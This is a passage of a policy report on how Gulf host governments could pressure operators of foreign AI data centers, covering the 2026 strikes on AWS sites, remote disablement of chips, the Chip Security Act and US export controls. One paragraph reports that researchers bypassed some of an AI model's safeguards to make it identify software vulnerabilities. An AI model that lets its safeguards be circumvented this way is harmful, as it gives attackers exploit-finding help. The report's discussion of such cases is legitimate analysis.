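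Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. Christian described it as regional and global, while Chan, writing for the Associated Press on March 3, called it localized and limited. The affected companies Christian names all serve the Gulf, which fits Chan's description better.

Losing the two Gulf regions did not visibly slow Amazon. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while it was charging nothing for at least some of its Gulf services. Amazon does not disclose how much the two regions had been earning.

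### Who could move and who could not

Within three days of the first strike, AWS was advising customers to move to other regions and to send traffic away from the Emirates and Bahrain. It later told them to use distant backups to restore anything they could no longer reach. Amazon said in a statement on the Bahrain disruption that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. By September, according to the AWS notice that Haranas quotes, most customers had re-established themselves elsewhere, either from backups or by copying surviving data.

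For customers that had prepared, the interruption was short compared with the months that the damaged sites were out of action. The business news site EnterpriseAM, which ran on AWS in the Emirates, reports in *Dubai’s data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem* that it was down for more than a day before switching to a backup. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its digital services after 48 hours, according to The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48 hour disruption* (2026), although the bank never said whether the AWS fire had caused the failure. EnterpriseAM also reports that AWS soon stopped posting public updates and wrote to affected customers directly, so better data may not appear.

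Christian says that data-residency rules barred government agencies, banks and health care providers from moving their data to a working region abroad, so they had to wait. Haunted Lighthouse (2026), a technology blog, says that the Emirati central bank requires financial institutions to keep their master records inside the country at all times. If so, the only lawful backup sites for a bank that relied on AWS were in the region that had just failed.

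By March 10 the central bank had loosened the rule, giving banks short-term permission to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which found no similar step elsewhere in the Gulf. Unlock Blockchain, a trade publication, reports that the central bank considered each request separately and did not change its policy permanently.

A host that wanted to pressure an operator could refuse such permission and keep the work in the country. But that work would belong largely to the host's own banks, hospitals and ministries. In the formula, data-residency law lowers S, which helps the host, but it also raises C, the host's own loss. The law seldom prevents an operator from moving work that serves foreigners, which the host could stop with less loss to itself.

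### How far the strikes resemble pressure from a host

Iran attacked these sites from outside, and the host governments wanted AWS back. The Emirati central bank changed its rules to help customers leave. A hostile host might instead delay data transfers or threaten the operator's local staff, so moving could take longer than it did in March.

In other ways the strikes were harsher than what a host would normally do. AWS had no warning, whereas disputes between governments usually build up over weeks or months, as they did before Uzbekistan evicted the Americans from Karshi-Khanabad. The attacks also destroyed equipment and data. A host that only cuts the power leaves the disks intact and can use the offer to restore it as leverage. An operator might then choose to wait or pay for a few weeks instead of moving, which AWS could not do in March.

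The greatest difference is that AWS was running websites, payment systems and databases, mostly on ordinary servers, and could spread them over dozens of other regions, while a large AI cluster needs thousands of scarce chips. Chan quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, warning that if several data centers in one zone fail, the rest may not have enough capacity for all the work. With AI chips, the same shortage could extend to an operator's whole network. The strikes are therefore good evidence that customers with backups can leave a country within days, but weak evidence that an operator could move a gigawatt of AI work elsewhere.

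### What happened to planned projects

The war changed the design of the Gulf's largest AI project but did not stop it. G42 had planned a single-site, 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, says the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, perhaps with some underground. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, was to continue on the original site with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

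Spreading data centers across the Emirates makes it harder for a missile attack to stop all of them. It does much less to protect an operator from the Emirati government, which has authority over every site in the country. An operator needs data centers in several countries for that, and some businesses seemed to be moving toward this arrangement. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that investors and analysts expected Europe to benefit as companies stored their data in more places, although they also expected the Emirates to stay active.

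Some investors hesitated. According to The Next Web, the developer Pure Data Center Group temporarily paused its investment decisions in the Middle East, and decisions on other projects were taking longer. Fattah and colleagues found local investors undeterred and international ones divided. After losing its sites in Bahrain, Amazon announced up to 50 megawatts of new capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028. Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, said it had seen no slowdown in demand, though a developer has an interest in saying so.

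CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the combined data center target of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates at 8–10 gigawatts. AWS's customers found room for their work elsewhere in a few days, but if the Gulf states build that much, an operator that had concentrated there could not. However, Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expects the biggest cloud companies to hedge by spreading their data centers around the world. He told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from those companies, the Gulf projects could turn into "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

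### Removing the machines

An operator that expects to lose a site for good might try to take its chips with it. Suppose a 100-megawatt center holds 833 Nvidia racks of 72 chips each, or about 60,000 chips. If each rack weighs 1.4 tonnes, together they weigh about 1,170 tonnes and would fill about a dozen cargo flights carrying 100 tonnes each. Workers would first have to drain the cooling pipes, disconnect the racks and pack them to survive the journey. At an assumed rate of 20 racks a day, chosen only for illustration, this would take about six weeks.

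The host can stop hardware from leaving much more easily than it can stop a file. It can post guards at the gate or hold the racks at customs, and it will probably notice the trucks arriving. The operator may also need a license from its home state before it can send the chips to a third country.

Even if the operator gets the racks out, it needs another building with 100 megawatts of power and suitable cooling. A new site takes about two years even in the faster countries, and the chips would earn nothing in the meantime. Removal therefore makes sense mainly for an operator that already has an empty hall with power and cannot get enough new chips to fill it. That could happen in a chip shortage, which Tom's Hardware warned might delay Amazon's repairs in the Gulf. But when power is scarcer than chips, the removed chips would sit in a warehouse and lose value.

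## What remote operation and remote disablement protect against

An operator that cannot get its machines out of a country can still try to make them useless to whoever takes them. *Remote disablement* means acting from outside the host country to make chips, software or a model unusable. The operator can withhold encryption keys, stop supplying new models and close users' accounts. Closing an account is routine, but some other methods, such as an off switch inside the chip, exist only as proposals.

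### Accounts and control software

Technicians at a data center replace broken parts and maintain the cooling, but they don't need the authority to start or assign computing jobs. The operator can reserve that authority for engineers abroad and close every local account within minutes if a dispute begins. Many host countries are exposed to this kind of lockout. Richardson and colleagues found that, among projects outside the United States reported to involve AI, American companies operated 56% by investment value and companies from the host country operated 19%.

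After such a lockout, the host would still have working chips. Its engineers could erase the servers, install a free operating system and download Nvidia's standard drivers. They would also have to regain control of the network switches and the cooling system, which might take weeks in a large cluster, but a host with good engineers could probably get the machines running again.

The operator also needs a connection to send its commands, and the host could cut the cables before entering the building. To guard against this, the operator could program the machines to stop unless they regularly receive permission from abroad. But then accidental damage to undersea cables could stop the whole center. According to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, damage to four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

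### Keys and model weights

Operators can encrypt the data and model weights on their disks and keep the keys in another country. The machines fetch a key when they start up. If the operator withholds it, the host country cannot read the disks. Some customers hold their own keys and can withhold them without the operator's help.

A running machine is more vulnerable because it has the weights in memory. *Confidential computing* reduces this risk by keeping data encrypted outside a protected part of the hardware. An operator can also check whether a chip has been tampered with. According to Nvidia, the chip signs a record of its configuration, and an Nvidia service compares the record with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The operator can then choose to release a key only to chips that pass.

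A host that wants to copy a model from memory has to keep the machines running, because the memory loses its contents without power. Cutting the electricity is the simplest way to shut down a data center, but it also eliminates the host's best chance of stealing the model.

An AI lab can also delete the copies of its weights in the host country and refuse to send any more. The host would still have the chips but would need another model to run on them. CSIS says China leads in open-source models, which anyone can download. The host's loss is therefore the difference between the best model it had and the best one it can download. That difference could matter a lot to a research institute but little to an office that summarizes documents.

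### Driver and firmware updates

Nvidia could stop supplying new versions of its drivers, the programs through which a computer uses a chip, and its firmware, the chip's own built-in program. It could do this on its own initiative or because its government told it to. The chips would keep running on the versions they already had, but security holes would stay open and newer AI software might not run on them. The host could not easily write its own firmware, because Nvidia's chips check for the company's digital signature. An update ban would therefore have little effect in the first weeks of a dispute and much more after a year or two.

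| What someone abroad can withhold | In use in late 2026? | Who can withhold it | What the host still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts and control software | Yes | The operator | Working chips that it could erase and set up again |
| Encryption keys | Yes | The operator, or customers that hold their own keys | Chips, and disks it cannot read |
| Model weights | Yes | The AI lab, by choice or on government orders | Chips that can run downloadable models |
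| Driver and firmware updates | Yes | The chip designer, by choice or on government orders | Chips running the last version it received |
| A license the chip needs to start | No, only proposed | The home state | A powered building and chips that will not start |

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's most advanced monitoring software is optional and cannot turn anything off. The company announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets data center owners track the temperature, power use and errors of their chips. Nvidia says that customers install it themselves and that it cannot change a chip's settings. The company has since released it free to everyone who runs its data center chips. The software's tampering check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older H100.

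The software can also estimate a chip's location. According to PC Guide, it measures how long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and is about as accurate as guessing from an internet address. If a reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the request, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometers of fiber, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

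*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that location checks would help catch smugglers and judges them the best available method if inspectors follow up on the leads. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced American chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us's bill log, *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

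The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate version would include it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On November 18, Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reported that the act was still under negotiation, with the final text due in December.

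Even if Congress passes the act in December 2026, it may change little for a year. The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the first requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill, according to Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the committee's text. Periodic inspections could satisfy that requirement without any new function in the chip. A study would be due within two years, and the department would have two more years after it to decide whether to require anything stronger.

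The act also stops well short of disablement. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that the draft bill did not require kill switches and that it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The bill left measures such as slowing a chip down to be studied later.

Location checks would do little against a host that seized a data center and left the chips in place, because the chips would still be at their licensed location. The checks would help if the host tried to move the chips or sell them to someone in China. Inspections could reveal a change of user, but the host decides whether to let the inspectors in.

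### The argument over kill switches

Nvidia's 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says the company's chips have no hidden way in and no remote off switch, and never should. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Hospitals use the chips in scanners and airports use them in radar systems, so a single built-in weakness could affect services well beyond AI labs. If the chips had an off switch, Nvidia argues, hackers and hostile governments would look for it, and foreign customers would stop trusting American technology.

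The company's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to unlock them. Researchers found flaws that would have let outsiders tamper with the system, and users distrusted it because the government had access.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, argues for much stronger controls. In 2025 he told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology for tracking chips, and independent experts agreed. He proposed rules that would also prevent a chip from starting without a valid export license. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and a check of that license before the chip could connect. Newsroom America's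 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the account he gave to MIT Technology Review.

Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the location checks in the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called these checks "potentially infeasible". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm the story.

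Other supporters want location checks but not necessarily an off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, says that working prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia has called software-based checks technically feasible. It argues that location checks would let Washington approve more exports, because officials would worry less about smuggling. Dorsey (2026) also backs the bill in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location checks alone could introduce new security holes.

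Nvidia sells chips abroad, so it has an obvious reason to oppose anything that makes them less attractive. Part of its argument is about secret access, but a startup license would be public and would not need to read anyone's data. Its point about a single weakness is harder to dismiss, because anyone who stole the power to refuse licenses, or found a flaw in the check, could stop chips in many countries at once. A host government would also worry that Washington itself might refuse licenses, as the system is designed to allow.

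### Three cases of withdrawn service

The evidence on remote cutoffs comes from email accounts and AI models. None of these cases involved a locked data center.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The loss seems to have been lasting. Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official but said it had never suspended its services to the court. It did not make clear who had closed the account. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative.

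Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, lost access to its Microsoft email and messaging on July 22, 2025, four days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara complained that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without warning, although neither Indian nor American law required this, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft, which did not deny the interruption, restored the service about eight days after the cutoff and said it was discussing the matter with the EU. An American company had cut off an Indian customer because of European law, so a host country may need to worry about more than one foreign government.

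The third cutoff affected far more people. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and only selected partners could use it. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

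On June 26, the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) put the expected number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Because American organizations regained Mythos 5 first, Leicht's argument in his June interview that foreigners had fared no worse than Americans was no longer true.

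Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow problem that did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company's later tests found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also said the government should have followed a transparent legal process. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity in exchange for the government lifting the controls.

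Washington did this by giving an order to an American company, Anthropic, without needing a switch in any chip. Anthropic then withdrew its newest models, regardless of where the machines running them were. Its older models kept working, so most customers lost only the advantage of the newer ones. A complete cutoff would do much more damage, and the June case is weak evidence of how readily Washington would order one against a friendly host.

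### What disablement changes in a dispute

Remote disablement works best against capture. If the operator closes its accounts, withholds its keys and removes its models, a host that seizes the machines cannot use them as intended. The host may eventually get them to do other work, but it cannot simply continue the business the way Egypt kept running the Suez Canal after seizing it. A startup license would go further and could leave the host with no working chips.

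Remote disablement doesn't protect against interruption. If a utility cuts the power, the operator loses the computing no matter who has the passwords, and locking the machines doesn't bring back any customers. An operator that permanently deletes its keys may even destroy data it would need after a settlement. Closing accounts and withholding keys are better suited to bargaining, because the operator can reverse both.

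The same tools also let the home state make threats of its own. *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, published by the law and security site Just Security, defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems to influence another country. It warns that companies can do this too, citing Elon Musk's control over Starlink satellite coverage in Ukraine.

A host is most vulnerable if its own public services depend on the same operator. Abu Dhabi residents use a platform called TAMM for health care, license renewals and car registrations, which G42 built with Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenAI. If the Emirates cut the power to an American data center and Washington responded by ordering Microsoft and OpenAI to withdraw from TAMM, residents would notice within hours. Washington could do this even if TAMM ran in a different building, because the companies control its services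 through the same kinds of accounts.

The threat raises C, the host's own loss. In the earlier example of a three-month stoppage, the operator's net loss was $200 million, the host's was $50 million, and the payment was $75 million. Suppose the home state can credibly threaten to cut off the host's ministries, which would cost the host another $110 million. The host's total loss is then $160 million, and the payment falls to $20 million. If the cutoff also cost the operator $20 million in lost sales, the payment would be $30 million. These amounts are invented, but they show how a host could keep control of the electricity and still lose most of its leverage.

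The host can reduce this danger by keeping essential services on machines and models that nobody abroad can withdraw. That costs money in peacetime, and the substitutes may not work as well. Making threats also hurts the home state, because it makes other customers wary, as the International Criminal Court's switch to openDesk suggests.

Some people hope that hosts could act together. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that middle powers pool their strengths, including Canadian and Norwegian energy, to secure access to the best American models. But he concedes that the Netherlands gained almost nothing from being home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The United States could retaliate against Dutch pressure through defense, finance and trade. A host with a large data center is in a much weaker position than a country with the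 world's only supplier.

### When a local company owns the chips

This protection against capture depends on a foreign company running the machines. If a local company such as G42 owns and operates the chips, it also has the administrator accounts. A foreign AI lab that rents the machines can withhold its keys and weights, but it cannot lock the owner out of the hardware. The host government can therefore order the local company to give the computing capacity to someone else, and the lab cannot block the transfer remotely.

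The home state would then have to rely on slower measures, such as stopping updates and refusing new chips. It can also attach conditions to the original sale, as Washington did with its security and reporting requirements for G42. A breach of those conditions would give Washington grounds for punishment, but the chips would keep working. A startup license would change this more than any other measure now under discussion, because the home state could stop chips that it does not operate.

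Local ownership makes capture more useful to the host but a complete stoppage less attractive, since a stoppage would hurt the host's own national company. The host would do better to keep the center running and end the foreign tenant's access.

Local ownership can also leave a government without full control. Just Security notes that Canada committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies still operate key facilities. A government in that position may own the building, but a foreign company can lock it out of the machines.

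### Staff, courts and digital embassies

The host's police can question the technicians, and its courts can order the local subsidiary to hand over data or keep a service running. If the subsidiary refuses, the courts can fine it or freeze its bank accounts. The operator can make such orders hard to carry out by not giving local staff any keys.

A local court can still penalize an operator for a cutoff. Microsoft restored Nayara's service within days of the lawsuit, although the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused it. The operator's home state can make conflicting demands. Richardson and colleagues point out that American and Chinese laws can compel companies to give their governments data, wherever the companies store it. An operator might therefore have to disobey either a local judge or its home state, and would have to decide which penalty would be worse.

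The digital embassies that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have proposed would settle some of these conflicts in advance by placing certain data or machines under a foreign country's law. Estonia set up an early example in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that bars local officials from entering without permission.

A Gulf state that signed such an agreement could give up the power to search the machines, demand data or decide whom they serve. In return, it might attract customers who would otherwise stay away. How much it gave up would depend on the agreement's terms, especially whether they covered only the data or also the operator and the building.

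Some countries may end up on both sides of this bargain. According to Just Security, France and the Emirates signed a framework in February 2025 for a 1-gigawatt data center in France for Emirati use, with "virtual data embassies" in both countries. If both governments build what they planned, each will have data to protect in the other's territory, and a French court order against Emirati data could lead to a similar order against French data in Abu Dhabi.

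Even a digital embassy normally needs electricity from outside the building. Unless the agreement also guarantees power, cooling water and data connections, the host can limit them while following every rule about the data.

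## Who controls the supply of replacement chips

A host that controls the electricity still needs chips to use it. Those chips go out of date within a few years, and the United States decides who may buy most of the replacements. Egypt did not depend on the Suez Canal's users to replace the canal, but a country with an AI data center needs more foreign chips with every generation.

### How American law follows a chip abroad

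American export law covers Nvidia's chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, a product made abroad can fall under American controls if its makers used certain American technology. The version for advanced chips still applied worldwide in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

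A seller that needs a license applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS can refuse the license or approve the sale with conditions. The November 2026 U.S. deal with Qatar, for example, sets requirements for physical access, remote access and checks on customers, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

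The buyer may need another license to ship the chips to a third country (a *re-export*) or to hand them to another user in the same country (an *in-country transfer*).

For years these controls did not cover the use of chips over the internet. BIS decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that required a license to ship to China.

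BIS narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a license for chips going to any data center that supplies a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of what Colossus 1 had in 2024. The rule also covers changes of use, so a data center that bought its chips legally may need a license before it takes on such customers. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

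A host that seized an American data center and rented it to Chinese companies would therefore break American law, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could only punish the host, not take the chips back. The penalties BIS lists for countries that tolerate evasion are import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. The last two matter mainly to a country that wants more American technology.

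### From the diffusion framework to the rules of December 2026

The Biden administration tried to control chip exports to nearly the whole world under one system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It required licenses worldwide but largely exempted 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. It limited how many chips most other countries, including the Gulf states, could import. Trusted companies from the United States and its allies could get a single authorization to build data centers around the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. They could put no more than 7% of their AI computing in any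 one country outside the allied group.

The 7% limit would have directly reduced the host's leverage. The operator in the earlier example, with 10 gigawatts of data centers and 5% of its capacity idle, could have had at most 700 megawatts in the Emirates. A stoppage there would have interrupted 665 megawatts of work, and idle machines in other countries could have taken over 465 megawatts of it.

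That limit never applied. In May 2025, shortly before Trump visited the Gulf, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Older rules requiring licenses for chips going to the Gulf stayed in force. BIS did not repeal the diffusion framework until November 2026, in a rule that also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of buyers there diverting chips to other countries.

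In December 2026 a buyer's need for a license depended on where it was and, in some places, who it was:

| Destination | License for advanced American AI chips |
|---|---|
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada | None on account of the country |
| United Arab Emirates | None for the government and approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Required |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required, except for companies with American headquarters if the seller meets reporting rules |

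Even in an allied country such as Britain or Japan, a data center needs a license to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Chips for a company headquartered in China have needed a license anywhere outside the United States since 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

An ally could also lose its exemption quickly. Under the November rule, the commerce secretary can add a country to the group of five after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security assistant. BIS put the rule into effect without first inviting comments.

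However, the exception for American companies limits how much Washington could pressure a host by withholding replacement chips. In Malaysia, the rule lets Washington refuse them to a Malaysian company but not to Microsoft. Washington would have to write a stricter rule to keep new chips out of an American-run data center there.

The operator can send its next chips to another country without any government rule. The US government can also stop a rival American company from moving into the abandoned site. Otherwise, a host could mistreat one operator and hope to fill the building with another's machines.

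### What the Emirates and Saudi Arabia received

In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, advertised a plan for 600,000 chips over three years.

Deliveries were much smaller. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not authorize 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain until November 2025, and describes them as enough for a 100-megawatt center in each country. Humain had received at least some chips by that December, but G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size by July 2026.

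| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 500,000 chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42 | 600,000 over three years for Humain | Up to 300,000 through 2028 |
| Permission | A first license for G42 in November 2025; no license for approved buyers since July 2026 | A first license for Humain in November 2025 | Washington agreed in November 2026 to authorize the exports |
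| Known deliveries | A "first batch" to G42 | At least some Blackwell chips | None announced with the deal |
| Who runs the chips | G42 and American companies | Humain | Qatar's national AI company, QAI, for up to 100,000; American companies for up to 200,000 |

Washington used the waiting period to make demands. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly pressed the Emirates to deliver promised investments before it approved the first chips, and then required strict security and reporting. The White House had also announced in May 2025 that the Emirates would pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. If the Emirates keep that promise, the United States will have Emirati property on its soil that it could act against in any dispute over American property in Abu Dhabi.

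The approvals also came after the Emirati national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing makes it harder to tell what the Emirates gave in exchange for the licenses, though it does not prove that the purchase influenced them.

Washington gave up much of this control in July 2026, when BIS moved the Emirates into the export category that includes many of America's closest allies. Just Security describes the resulting access as "near-unfettered" and says G42 could now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions.

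Lawyers read the rule more narrowly. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that BIS has to approve each company. The list of approved companies includes G42, its cloud business Core42 and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Other companies in the Emirates, including subsidiaries of American companies, can apply to join it (Conventus Law, 2026).

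With a list of approved companies, Washington could remove G42 without affecting Amazon. But it would have to act openly. Under the old system, officials could hold back chips by leaving an application unanswered, as they did for months in 2025.

The Emirates seem to have offered little new in exchange. Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners, which would put it more directly under American law.

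This is the best evidence so far of a Gulf host benefiting from its relationship with Washington, but the Emirates did not threaten any data center. They had supported the United States in the war with Iran, and they had money, energy and connections to people close to Trump. The case suggests that a host can get better access to chips by being useful to Washington, but it doesn't show that a host could get the same access by cutting a data center's power.

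Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment in July, and Just Security expects the Saudis to ask for it. A host that wants equal status with its neighbor has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington in the meantime.

### What refusal does to a host's threat

In the earlier example, the operator stood to lose $200 million and the host $50 million, so the host could extract $75 million. It can extract less if Washington might refuse to supply replacement chips. Suppose the next set of chips would bring the host $300 million in taxes, electricity sales and other income, and let p be the probability that Washington refuses to supply them if the host carries out its threat. The host's expected loss then rises by 300p million dollars, so the payment falls to half of (200 − 50 − 300p) million dollars.

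A 25% chance of refusal halves the payment to $37.5 million, and a 50% chance reduces it to zero. The figures are invented, but they show that a likely enough refusal by Washington can reduce the payment, even if it isn't certain, when the host has a lot of future business to lose.

A host has the most leverage just after an operator installs new chips, when the chips earn the most and the next replacement is years away. A government planning one large demand should therefore make it soon after a delivery.

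Operators that stagger their purchases, as Microsoft does, make this harder, because some chips are always on order. Washington can get the same effect by approving chips in stages. If Qatar has received 50,000 of its 300,000 chips when a dispute begins, it could still lose the other 250,000. Once all 300,000 have arrived, it can threaten more chips and has less to lose from a halt in deliveries, unless it is already negotiating over the next batch.

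The threat works only if Washington also rewards good behavior. If chips arrive late or never arrive no matter what the host does, the host gains nothing by restraining itself. The long wait for Emirati chips in 2025 and Trump's threat to tax foreign data centers weaken the incentive.

### When refusal is a weak threat

A host may expect no more American chips because relations have already broken down, because Washington has decided to move its computing back to the United States, or because the operator was going to leave anyway. The host then has no future deliveries to protect, so the $300 million in the formula falls to zero and the payment returns to $75 million.

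Refusing to supply replacement chips also takes effect slowly, because the chips already installed keep running, and older designs have stayed useful for six years or more. In Leicht's scenario of a host that changes sides in a conflict between the United States and China, only the installed chips would matter. A government that thought the conflict would decide its future would be unlikely to give up its plans in order to protect a chip delivery due in 2029.

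Refusing to supply chips can also cost the home state's own companies money. If an American operator has a powered building in the host country and nowhere else to put its new machines, a refusal leaves the building half empty. Suppose this would cost the operator $200 million and the probability of refusal is 50%. The American side's expected loss then rises by $100 million, and the host's payment goes from zero to $50 million. If the operator would lose $300 million, the same as the host, the payment returns to $75 million. If the operator would lose more than $300 million, a refusal would hurt the American side more than the host.

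Such a loss is plausible where power is scarce. At the Carnegie study's rate of about $550 million for a year's delay, waiting just over six months for another site might cost about $300 million. Washington's threat then becomes less believable because the operator would lobby against carrying it out.

Nvidia would lose much less. When customers want more chips than it can make, it can sell a refused shipment to someone else. That changes if the world runs short of powered buildings before chips. Nvidia also has an interest in keeping the Gulf open. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company remained committed to the region in October.

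The Gulf's advantage in electricity has shrunk. Before the war, the Emirates could connect a data center slightly faster than the United States. Just Security estimates that returns on a center in the Emirates would probably fall below those on one in the United States if the war added six months to construction, 10% to building costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital cost. An American operator that could build in either country would then lose less if Washington stopped its shipments to the Emirates.

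Other hosts also compete for chips. Nvidia says its partners plan to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030 (Dow Jones, *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*, 2026). If those projects and Qatar's succeed, Washington could redirect chips from a troublesome host to a neighbor.

### What Huawei could supply

A host that loses access to Nvidia might turn to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Huawei would need spare chips to sell, but public estimates suggest it had few. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. Kessler oversaw the controls meant to hold Huawei back, so he had a reason to choose a low estimate.

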